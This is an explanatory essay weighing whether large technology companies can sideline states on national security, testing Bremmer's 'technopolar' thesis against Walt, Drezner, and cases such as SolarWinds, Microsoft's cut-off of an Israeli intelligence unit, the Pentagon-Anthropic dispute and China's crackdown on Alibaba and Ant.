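# Do Large Technology Companies Rival the State in National Security? How to Assess Where Power Sits

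## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to judge it

Governments and their armed forces buy much of their computing, communications and software from a few large technology companies. These are the firms that dominate cloud computing, operating software, online platforms, satellite internet, AI chips or frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day), and most are American. Some writers argue that the companies now rival the state in national security and can sideline it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer calls such an order "technopolar". Others reply that states still command the companies, or that governments have turned them into instruments.

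The US military buys a wide range of services from these companies. In June 2026 the Navy ordered cloud hosting (storage and processing rented in a supplier's data centres) from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (Smith, 2026, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*). The Pentagon runs staff email and documents on Microsoft 365, and Microsoft's identity software checks who is logging in and what they may open. Its internal platform for AI models, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at the end of August 2026. The platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*. AI models run on specialised chips, which come from even fewer suppliers.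 According to Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC accounts for 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking. Companies have also provided Ukraine with satellite links and cyber defence. SpaceX's Starlink network has carried much of the Ukrainian army's front-line traffic since 2022, and Microsoft reported that its analysts warned Kyiv of destructive cyberattacks hours before Russia invaded that February.

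### The four parts of the claim

A company sidelines a state when it gets its way against a government's settled decision on a security matter. None of these purchases shows that this has happened, since armies also buy ordinary goods such as boots from companies. Large technology companies can sideline a state through what they supply only if four things are true together. Supply has to be concentrated, with a few firms holding most of it. The state has to depend on them, so that it would lose a lot for a long time if a supplier stopped serving it. The company has to want a different outcome from the one the government wants (divergence), and it has to prevail.

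In an invented country, the army sends its orders over a satellite network. Only two firms sell such links, and switching between them would take the army a year because it would need new terminals and training. The cabinet decides to move a brigade into a disputed border valley. The firm that serves the army tells the cabinet it does not want its network used in that fight and turns off coverage over the valley, so the cabinet keeps the brigade at home. All four conditions hold, and the firm has sidelined the government.

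Changing one fact at a time changes what the case shows. If twenty firms sold the same links over the same terminals, the army would sign with another by the end of the week and the brigade would march. If there were only two firms but the army had its own radio network, slower but good enough, the blackout would be a nuisance. If the firm turned off coverage because the cabinet asked it to, in order to keep an insurgent group off the air, people in the valley would see the same dead screens, but the firm would not have defied the government. Finally, the firm might object and cut the link, and the cabinet might then invoke an emergency law, send officials to the firm's control room and restore coverage by evening. The ability to impose a decision on a company that objects is called override, and no company sidelines a government that has it and is willing to use it.

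Concentration often produces dependence, but a buyer can also become dependent through its own choices. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model". The model came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the department had fallen out with the company over contract terms. A shortage of sellers can't have been the whole cause, because the Pentagon had also awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, and was already using Gemini for unclassified work. After the break early in the year, the department had to move its classified systems to other suppliers, and by 10 September Michael estimated that the transfer was about 90 percent complete. The time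 the move took is a fair first measure of how dependent the department was, but the estimate comes from an official with every reason to make the move look easy, and it leaves out whatever the forces lost in the meantime.

The size of a contract is a poor guide to either condition. Collins (2026), in *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War*, described a deal that combines the department's existing Oracle licences into one contract and should save $441 million over the decade. That looks more like a large customer using its bargaining power than a captive one accepting the supplier's price. The Pentagon's information systems agency is also seeking offers for a cloud contract worth as much as $21.6 billion, according to Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*. But Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next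 giant cloud-service contract vehicle*, reported that the agency wants to bring in suppliers beyond the four big cloud firms, so spending could rise while dependence on any one of them falls. It is unclear whether newcomers can take much of the work, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 percent of the world cloud market in 2024, according to Bosoer (2026), *Between retreat and return*.

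Concentrated suppliers can also endanger a state without defying it. In the border valley, a botched software update or an intruder in the firm's network would cut off the brigade's communications as completely as a deliberate shut-off. Such outages and breaches belong to a separate dispute about whether concentration weakens or strengthens security. One state can also use a company against another. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, summarises the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how governments turn corporate networks and supply chains into weapons. Their example is the United States, whose near monopoly on internet information flows lets it surveil other countries. Such a network is a chokepoint, a place others must pass through and where someone can deny them access. In these cases the company obeys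 a state, and the state that loses has lost to another state, so they are examples of state power rather than corporate defiance.

### Three kinds of power

It is harder to tell whether a company has prevailed than the invented case makes it look, because power does not always involve an open quarrel. Political scientists have described at least three kinds of power.

The plainest account comes from Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, published in 1957. A has power over B in so far as A can get B to do something B would otherwise not do. Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right. They do, and he has no power over them at all, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves traffic off its usual course does have power. Dahl turns this into a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that B acts in a certain way when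 A makes a threat or request, and p₂ the chance that B acts that way without it. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂.

If a student would read a book over the holidays with probability 0.01 when left alone and 0.99 when threatened with failing the course, the teacher's M is 0.98. For a technology company, p₁ would be the chance that a ministry drops an operation after the company threatens to withdraw a service, and p₂ the chance that the ministry would have dropped it without the threat. Knowing that a ministry backed down is not enough to determine either probability, and p₂ is usually harder to estimate.

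Dahl also separates the base of power (the resources someone could draw on) from its means (how they use them), its scope (which of B's actions it reaches) and its amount. A good deal of writing about large technology companies stays with the base. Bosoer, for instance, notes that Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026, and that such valuations exceed the GDP of several countries. Dahl calls the base inert until someone exploits it. (A stock-market value and a year's national output are not the same kind of quantity anyway.)

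Scope is a bigger problem for calling firms and states "rivals". Dahl can get ten students to a Friday exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He asks who has more power and finds no valid way to put the two on one scale. It is at least as hard to rank a firm that can cut off a satellite link against a state that can tax, jail and conscript. There is probably no answer to which is more powerful in general, but we can often tell which one gets its way over a given service in a given dispute.

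Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought that researchers who watch only decisions overlook something at least as important. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) they called it "nondecision-making", which means confining actual decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Suppose defence ministry officials would like every software contract to include the right to run the product without the vendor's servers. They never draft the clause, because the vendor's staff sit on the committee that sets procurement standards and have let it be known that serious customers don't ask for such things. The vendor gets what it wanted without a vote or refusal that a researcher could observe.

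Nondecisions are hard to identify. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept fails to separate issues that somebody covertly kept off the agenda from issues excluded by the general bias of institutions, and that the ordinary study of decisions can explain whatever the concept explains. This is a serious objection for anyone trying to count cases, since silence on a subject fits almost any theory. It seems reasonable to accept a nondecision as evidence only where keeping the issue off the agenda left some trace, such as a withdrawn draft or an official's account of a warning.

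Bachrach and Baratz are also stricter than Dahl about open disputes. For them, A exercises power over B only when their aims conflict, B gives way, and B does so for fear of losing something it values more than what it gives up. Their example is an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power, because the rifle played no part in the man's decision. If a saboteur runs on and the sentry shoots him dead, that is force, because the order failed. A company that willingly does what a ministry wants resembles the obedient soldier, and its obedience is no evidence that the ministry could compel it. A company that cuts a link after the ministry has ignored its warnings is using force by this definition. Under the four-part test, the company still prevails if the operation stops.

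They also warn about "anticipated reactions", an idea they take from the political theorist Carl Friedrich. A president whose bills always pass may be sending Congress only the bills it will accept. Similarly, a defence ministry whose cloud supplier never refuses it may have learned what not to ask for, so an unbroken record of corporate obedience is weaker evidence of state control than it looks. The same doubt applies to a company whose requests a government always grants.

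The third kind is structural power, a term from Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes her 1988 definition of it as the power "to decide how things shall be done". Whoever holds it shapes the choices open to others without having to give orders. Strange traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. A good technological example, from Weymouth, is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming interface for its chips, which has become the de facto standard for AI development. A defence laboratory that has written its software for CUDA must rewrite code to use a competitor's chips, even though Nvidia has given it no orders.

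In *Structural power*, Stefano Guzzini complained that writers use the term "structural power" in three senses: indirect institutional power (changing the setting in which others bargain), nonintentional power (effects on others that nobody aimed at) and impersonal power (advantages that come from the system itself). Nvidia presumably built CUDA to sell chips, so the power it gains from a weapons laboratory's dependence on CUDA is nonintentional. The company sidelines the government only if it uses that dependence to obtain something the government has decided against.

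Weymouth goes further and calls the leading AI firms "digital warlords" whose authority lies outside state control. The chip figures and the CUDA example support claims of concentration and structural power, but they don't show that states have lost override. Much of Weymouth's article describes governments reining the companies in or recruiting them, using tools such as export controls on advanced chips. Strange at first grouped companies with the state, attributing structural power in 1988 to "the United States government and the corporations dependent upon it". By 1996, in *The Retreat of the State*, which Reis quotes, she wrote that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues.

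### Whose interest, and which state

Divergence presupposes that the state wants something in particular, but what it wants is often unclear. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that "national interest" and "national security" may mean different things to different people, so anyone can use them as attractive labels for a policy they already favour. He described security as some degree of protection for values a nation already has, and people disagree about both which values deserve protection and how much danger they face. In the debates over the St Lawrence Seaway, the shipping route between the Great Lakes and the Atlantic, people on both sides appealed to national security. Supporters cited the route's value for defence in wartime, while some opponents stressed how vulnerable it would be to attack.

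The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raises the same difficulty. The company insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted the models for "all lawful purposes" and, when talks broke down, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The two designations went to different courts. Vincent reported that Michael accused the company of shopping for the California court that had ruled on one of them, and that he placed his hopes in the federal appeals court in Washington, which had not suspended the other. The department had one view of what American security required, but judges could rule that it had acted on that view unlawfully. Congress could legislate on either side, a president might overrule the department, and the public might want something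 none of them had proposed.

A company that wins such a case in court has not sidelined the state under the definition above, because a court is part of the state and a ministry's decision isn't settled while a court may still strike it down. A president's order that the courts have upheld and the legislature has left alone is settled, and a company that defeats such an order has done something much more remarkable. This definition leaves out cases where a company and a president agree on a policy that the legislature or most of the public opposes. That may be a grave matter for democracy, but "sidelining" is a confusing word for it because the company and the executive want the same thing. Companies are divided too. In 2018 Google employees pressed their employer to back out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, so for a while there was no single answer to what "Google" wanted.

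Which state one has in mind matters at least as much. A company's home state is the one whose law and police can reach its headquarters, owners and main assets. The cabinet of the invented country could send officials to the control room only because the room was on its own soil. If the control room were abroad, the cabinet would have roughly the leverage of any large customer: a contract, a budget, the threat of shutting the firm out of the local market, and some hold over whatever staff and equipment the firm keeps in the country. For anything more, it would have to ask the firm's home government, which may have reasons to refuse or may have ordered the blackout itself. People in the valley could not tell from the shut-off alone whether the company had chosen it or its home government had ordered it.

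Bosoer observes that the US government is one of the few not claiming greater "digital sovereignty", or control over the digital systems it relies on, and suggests it faces little pressure to do so because most of the companies are American and largely aligned with political power. Other governments have turned to diplomacy with the companies. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the European Union's foreign service followed with an office in 2022. But Bosoer also reads the Anthropic dispute as a sign that such firms may increasingly challenge their home state's authority as well as extend its reach abroad.

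A home government may also have the power to constrain a company and prefer not to use it. Reis, following Farrell and Newman, argues that Washington chose to privatise the internet and exploit it for national power when it could have joined other states in regulating it. Such restraint can look like weakness from outside, but it is little evidence of what the government could do if the company defied it. A foreign customer of the same company does not have this choice between constraining it and holding back.

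## The view that technology companies are rival power centres

The best-known case for treating technology companies as rival powers is Ian Bremmer's essay "The Technopolar Moment", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021. Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that a handful of very large technology companies had gathered enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. In a talk about the essay that month, *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021), he said he had never felt this way about oil companies or banks, because they do business in physical space, which always lies inside some government's territory.

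### Bremmer's argument

Bremmer first argues that technology companies make the rules in digital space. They built it, and they write its algorithms, hold its data and decide what users may do there. *The next great game*, from his media company GZERO Media, puts this most strongly, saying that governments make the laws of the physical world but technology companies have "final authority" in the digital one.

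In passages of the essay reprinted in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, Bremmer next argues that this space is a vast territory that governments "do not and cannot fully control". People increasingly work, shop and form political opinions online, and the companies also supply much of what a modern society runs on offline. Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, dominate payments, online shopping and logistics in China. Governments rely on the companies too, increasingly for national security. Bremmer concludes that the companies hold a form of sovereignty, and that anyone who wants to understand the balance of power in ten or twenty years must consider the companies' goals.

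He sorts technology companies into three types by what they want from governments and sketches a future for each type in which it prevails. He restated these futures in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* and revised the theory to say that some techno-utopians were now trying to capture the state.

| Type | What it wants from governments | Bremmer's examples in 2021 | The future if it prevails |
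|---|---|---|---|
| Globalist | To be left alone, and to shape whatever rules governments do write | Apple, Tencent | Companies become the main sovereigns of a global digital order; the US and China avoid a technology cold war, and Europe gains influence as a writer of rules |
| Nationalist, or "national champion" | A close partnership with the home state | Microsoft, Amazon to a degree, Google a little; Huawei in China | States retake control of a divided internet, and other countries have to line up with Washington or Beijing |
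| Techno-utopian | For governments to fade away while companies take over their work | Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; some projects of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Central banks and federal governments matter less, and companies provide the social contract or nobody does |

Bremmer said it was too early to pick a winner. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* read him as expecting a fairly ordinary outcome, in which the companies would be important players in the rivalry between the United States and China.

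Bremmer's typology fits badly with his claim about national security. He places Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, towards the nationalist end, among companies that regard governments as partners. His sorting implies that some of the firms best able to obstruct their home state are among the least likely to want to. The labels are also imprecise. In the talk, he described Microsoft as leaning towards national champion, while Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) summarised the essay as counting Microsoft and Apple among the firms that aim to be global players.

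### SolarWinds and the January 2021 removals

Bremmer relies heavily on two events. In the first, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, and hid code in an Orion update. Nearly 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, received the update, and the intruders then chose a smaller group to spy on. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, also by Bremmer, quotes the essay's claim that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command, "first discovered and cut off the intruders".

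The security firm FireEye was the first to discover the SolarWinds breach. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that its Orion software was compromised. Microsoft informed several federal agencies that intruders had got into their unclassified systems. On 13 December the government's cybersecurity agency issued an emergency directive to federal agencies, and three days later the White House activated a group to coordinate the response.

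"Cut off" is also an overstatement. The hidden code contacted a web domain for instructions. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took over that domain and made it send a reply that, under certain conditions, caused the code to shut down. FireEye warned that this would not remove the intruders from networks where they had already installed other ways in, and that they had done so quickly in the cases it had seen.

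In *A moment of reckoning* (2020), Microsoft argued from the episode that "governments cannot take effective action alone", because private firms own most digital infrastructure and usually see attacks first. The company said it was notifying more than 40 customers whom the attackers had singled out, about 80 percent of them in the United States. Microsoft sells security products, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but federal agencies partly agreed. They told the GAO, for *Cybersecurity* (2022), that working with companies had made their response more efficient, and that sharing information with other agencies was often slow and difficult.

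Two further details complicate the picture of a company standing in for a state. First, Microsoft complained in the same post that its federal contracts restricted it from telling one part of the government that another part was under attack. It thought the rule harmful, but lobbied the incoming administration to change it instead of ignoring it. Second, ProPublica reported that the hackers took sensitive data from federal agencies through a flaw in a Microsoft product. It found that Andrew Harris, an engineer at the company, had discovered the flaw in 2016 and pressed for a fix for years, but the company rebuffed him each time. The safety of federal data therefore depended on when a private firm chose to repair its software. This is good evidence of dependence but no evidence of sidelining, because Microsoft and the government both wanted the Russians out.

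The second event followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of Donald Trump, who was still president. Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that rioters had used, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. PayPal and Stripe suspended accounts tied to the riot. Bremmer stresses that the companies acted voluntarily while Congress, the executive and the courts failed to act. That is unfair to Congress, which reconvened the same night to certify the election and whose lower house impeached Trump a week later. But Twitter, rather than anyone in government, decided whether the president could go on addressing his followers on its platform, and it did so within two days.

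The companies had a great deal of power here by Dahl's measure, since the accounts would almost certainly have stayed open if the companies had done nothing. The scope of that power was narrow, though, because Trump lost his largest direct audience but kept every legal power of the presidency, including command of the armed forces. The companies also did not override any settled government decision, because no branch had decided that Trump must have an account or that Parler must have a host. As with Microsoft, some of the companies that responded to the danger had helped to create it. Axios noted that many critics blamed Facebook for giving people a platform on which to organise the riot.

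### Does making the rules amount to sovereignty?

A sovereign's decision is final because no higher authority can reverse it. The owner of a shopping centre decides who may trade there and can throw people out, but is not sovereign, because a judge can order a tenant readmitted and send bailiffs to enforce the order. Courts can likewise overrule Facebook's rules for its users wherever they can reach its money, staff or servers. Even Facebook's freedom to drop a president's account is one that American law gives to private publishers.

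Bremmer concedes most of this. He calls corporations "state creations" and points out that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace are all in territories that states control. He says states therefore have leverage over the companies, and that the companies' takeover of state functions is "to some extent a policy choice". These points are hard to reconcile with the claim that companies have "final authority".

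The best reply drops the strict legal meaning of sovereignty and rests on who governs in practice. A judge can strike down a rule or restore an account, but cannot run the ranking system that determines what hundreds of millions of people see in the next hour, and would need the company's engineers to explain how that system works in order to change it. Court orders also arrive late, often after the election or riot is over. Bremmer made a version of this reply in 2025. The European Union had passed two major laws on digital markets and services, US regulators had taken companies to court, and India, South Africa and Brazil had cracked down on platforms, but he thought none of this had changed who writes the rules.

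Events in 2026 give the reply some support. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September at which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties, so the companies still police themselves.

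A government's reasons for agreeing to this matter more than the fact that it signed. In *How technology is reshaping the world order*, the legal scholar Bradford (2026) argues that governments are reluctant to rein in technology companies because the companies have become central to economic growth and national security. This raises the problem of anticipated reactions again, since outside observers cannot tell whether a government holds back because it fears losing a supplier or because it likes the results. The reply therefore establishes that companies govern digital life from day to day and that states seldom interfere, but not that a state would fail if it seriously wanted to interfere. "Sovereignty" is the wrong word for authority that depends on others choosing not to interfere.

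The premise that governments cannot fully reach digital space is plausible largely because of the word "fully", since no government fully controls even its own streets. China is a counterexample to the stronger claim that states cannot reach the companies when it matters. Bremmer himself says the country once had a techno-utopian in Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, but no longer does because its rulers do not want that model to exist. The Week adds that Apple, an American firm, removed a Koran app at the Chinese government's request. The premise is much closer to the truth for a small country that has no hold over a company's headquarters and accounts for little of its sales.

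The safest of Bremmer's three premises is that economic and military life is moving into digital space, but this alone does not show that technology companies hold power over states. A defence ministry can run software on its own machines without giving the vendor control over its work. Microsoft (2025), in a statement about its work for Israel, said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. A company gains a hold over an army through operational control, the continuing ability to limit, alter or switch off a product after the customer has it. Vendors usually have this control over rented cloud services but not over copies of a program on disconnected machines. The share of a ministry's work that runs on rented cloud services would therefore be a better measure of a company's hold than how digital the ministry has become.

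### Control over what AI is made from

Weymouth's account of "digital warlords" defines infrastructural AI power as private firms' capacity to govern access to AI systems by controlling their technical foundations, and it relies less on the idea of a separate digital realm. The sociologist Michael Mann had used "infrastructural power" in 1984 for a state's capacity to organise society through administration. Weymouth finds such firms at three levels. Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML control advanced chipmaking; Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba rent out computing power; and OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek build the leading models. Older multinationals got their influence from lobbying, jobs and production. AI firms can also decide who can use the technology and on what terms, and OpenAI's conditions of use work as private rules with worldwide reach.

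Historical warlords flourished where institutions were weak, and Weymouth thinks trade law is similarly weak because it was designed to discipline states, not firms. Governments could compensate workers who lost jobs to imports, but no payment makes up for losing authority over a strategic technology. Technology firms trade access to their systems for benefits such as cheap energy. Governments respond with what Weymouth calls strategic digital sovereignty. They impose export controls, require data to stay within their borders, ban foreign platforms, and form "techno-blocs", alliances that include the dominant firms as well as other governments.

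Weymouth's account explains why access to a handful of suppliers has become a matter for foreign ministries. It is less convincing about whom governments fear. Weymouth reads the new controls as a response to the firms' power, yet the American controls on chips and the Chinese controls on raw materials are aimed largely at each other. Two states competing for the same technology would probably adopt much the same measures even if every chipmaker obeyed its government. The warlord comparison also suggests more independence than the firms have. Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, TSMC needs ASML's machines, and the makers of AI models need all three. Each of these suppliers is within reach of some government's police, so the firms that depend on them have reason to be fairly cautious.

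### Middle powers at the negotiating table

Writers in 2026 concluded that states that house none of these firms must now deal with companies as well as governments. In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had warned middle powers at Davos to get a place "at the table" or end up "on the menu". Newman's *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) replied that private companies had reached the table first. One of its examples is a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use its model Claude against US Navy warships. If that account is correct, a company was doing work that would once have fallen to an intelligence service. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that the labs are important because they hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the understanding of what those models can and cannot do. A minister who wants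 to know what a model could do to the country's power grid may have to ask the firm that made it.

Carney's own wording was more guarded. As quoted in Noema's *Middle-Power Multilateralism In A Hard Power World*, he said that decades of chasing efficiency left countries dependent on the great powers, "sometimes even individual corporations", for things essential to their sovereignty. He had good reason to put states first. A European government cannot rely on a deal with an American AI lab if Washington can forbid the lab to honour it, so it needs Washington's consent too. Newman says that states have not become bystanders, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a government willing to punish a company that supposedly ranks alongside states.

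Europeans disagree about whether to bargain with the labs at all. Some would offer building permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centres in return for access to the best models, and others would build on Europe's industrial expertise. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks both and predicts that tying European industry to American labs will deepen its capture by them. On this view, having to negotiate with a company is already a sign of weakness, and the proposed terms would weaken Europe further.

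### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025 Microsoft decided on its own to cut off services to part of the Israeli military. The decision was prompted by an investigation that *The Guardian* published on 6 August with two Israeli and Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. They reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store a huge number of intercepted phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians. Employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for months, and an earlier review had found no breach. On 15 August Microsoft announced another review, by the law firm Covington & Burling.

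Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and had not opened the customer's files, out of respect for customers' privacy. The records supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had the power to cut off these services but had needed the newspaper's reporting to know when to do so, and Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that the company could not access.

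The unit kept most of what it needed. It had gathered the calls itself, as eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* explains, and used Azure to store and analyse them. According to the *Guardian* report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the paper's request for comment. Microsoft continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the defence ministry with other products, some for military purposes. The ministry also had government cloud contracts with other providers, which Microsoft could not see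 into.

Smith reminded his staff that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and said that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. That description fits Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200. The company wanted something different from what the unit wanted, and it used its operational control. But the unit could go to other providers, so there is little sign that the surveillance stopped. If Amazon and Google had refused the data in the same week, Unit 8200 would have had to build its own storage or give up part of the archive, and the case for calling the companies a rival power would be much stronger.

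## The view that states still hold the upper hand

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer's "The Technopolar Moment" in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021, a few weeks after it appeared. He wrote that anyone betting on who will shape the future should bet on states. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints his main reasons, which concern protection, loyalty and law.

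### What companies need from states

The number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945. Walt attributes this to national groups' hope that a state of their own will bring security and self-rule, and he suggests that Kurds or Palestinians could attest to the value of having one. In an emergency such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the financial crisis of 2008, people turn to their government rather than to Apple's Tim Cook or Google's Sergey Brin. States also decide when and whom to fight, and in nearly every country citizens then risk their lives for them, which no technology company can ask of its users.

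Companies also rely on the state's law. Governments gave them limited liability, legal personhood and, in the United States, Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A cloud firm needs a land registry to prove that it owns its data centre, police to keep intruders out and a court to make customers pay. A government can also use the law against a company. Walt points out that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei lost its supply of advanced chips because the American government blocked the sales. Although that government had no authority over Huawei's headquarters, it could restrict the suppliers Huawei needed.

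The Week noted that governments can limit or even break up technology companies, which have no such power over governments. It also did not expect Mark Zuckerberg to build roads, pay pensions or raise an army.

These arguments count heavily against the idea that companies are turning into states, but less against the narrower claim that a state may be unable to fight without a company's service, since conscripting more soldiers won't restore a satellite link. Walt's point about emergencies also has an exception. During the SolarWinds breach, several federal agencies learned from Microsoft that intruders were in their systems. Alex Pentland of MIT, commenting on Walt's article for Boston Global Forum, called the choice between states and technology a false dichotomy. He thought China could not govern so completely without technology, which suggests that a state can control its technology companies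 and still need them.

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, made a more empirical case in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*. He wrote it in 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and looked at how companies had fared against governments over the previous year. Washington had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China, even though the rules hurt Apple and Intel, which had large interests there. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, which exposed the purchase to a possible American security review. He had also promised to follow the European Union's new law on digital services. Drezner thought Musk was simply trying not to anger any government he could not ignore, and saw no sign that he was playing governments off against each other.

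Marxists argue that the state depends structurally on capital, because governments need growth and jobs and so must keep investors content. Drezner replies that capital also depends structurally on the state. He grants that technology companies have some independent effect on world politics, but calls it "bonkers" to treat them as states with unchecked influence. He adds that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew attention to the power of multinational companies half a century earlier, and that decades of research then showed that multinationals had not transformed world politics.

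Drezner cited Meta's falling share price and coming layoffs as evidence against the technopolar view, but Meta recovered, and a bad year on the stock market is weak evidence about a company's relations with governments anyway. The chip controls are much better evidence, because a government imposed a security policy on companies that stood to lose by it.

### China's crackdown

The strongest evidence that a state can control its technology companies comes from China. In late October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay and was about to raise about $34 billion, then a world record, by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, which the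 authorities had already approved.

Other agencies followed. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. It fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan that October. Didi, the dominant ride-hailing company, listed in New York at the end of June 2021. Within days the internet regulator opened a data security investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, and in July 2022 the internet regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan.

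Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, and Chinese technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in market value. The crackdown frightened investors, but China's pandemic lockdowns, rising interest rates and the threat of forced removal from American exchanges also pushed prices down. The fines were small compared with these losses. A company can pay a fine of 4 percent of sales out of one year's profits, but it cannot easily borrow, hire or plan when investors think the next order could close a line of business.

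Chinese leaders began promising support for the platform companies in spring 2022, as growth slowed. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said the campaign to correct the platforms' financial businesses was basically complete. Regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan that July, which investors took as the end of the matter. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

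The episode refutes any general claim that technology companies have outgrown states. Ant and Alibaba had hundreds of millions of users and held a large share of the country's payments, but could not keep a listing that the government wanted stopped. Drezner gives another Chinese example, from Washington Post reporting on the Trump administration's first attempt to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok. A TikTok insider told the paper that Beijing would rather see TikTok die than let an American buyer have its algorithms. That is one anonymous person's account of Beijing's thinking, but it fits how Chinese regulators treated the other firms.

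Most of these disputes concerned financial risk, competition and personal data. Didi's case came closest to national security, but even there the government was not asking for a service its army needed. Regulators also spared most makers of chips and telecoms equipment, industries the leadership wanted to expand. The crackdown therefore shows that the Chinese government can override a company when it can bear the disruption, but not how it would treat a supplier its forces could not replace.

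The Ant case shows even less about democracies. No independent court could block the Chinese regulators, no opposition party defended Ma, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. An American company in the same position could ask a judge to suspend the order, fund sympathetic candidates and complain to a free press. These protections make overriding a company slower and less certain, but a democratic government can still do it. The government may lose in court and have to give way, but if it wins, the order becomes harder for the company to resist.

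### Override in democracies

American controls on chip exports are a good test of state power because they set the US government against the world's most valuable company. Nvidia (2026) describes in its annual report how the rules tightened. In August 2022 the government began to require licences for sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, both used for AI. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to weaker chips, including two that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits. In April 2025 it added the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

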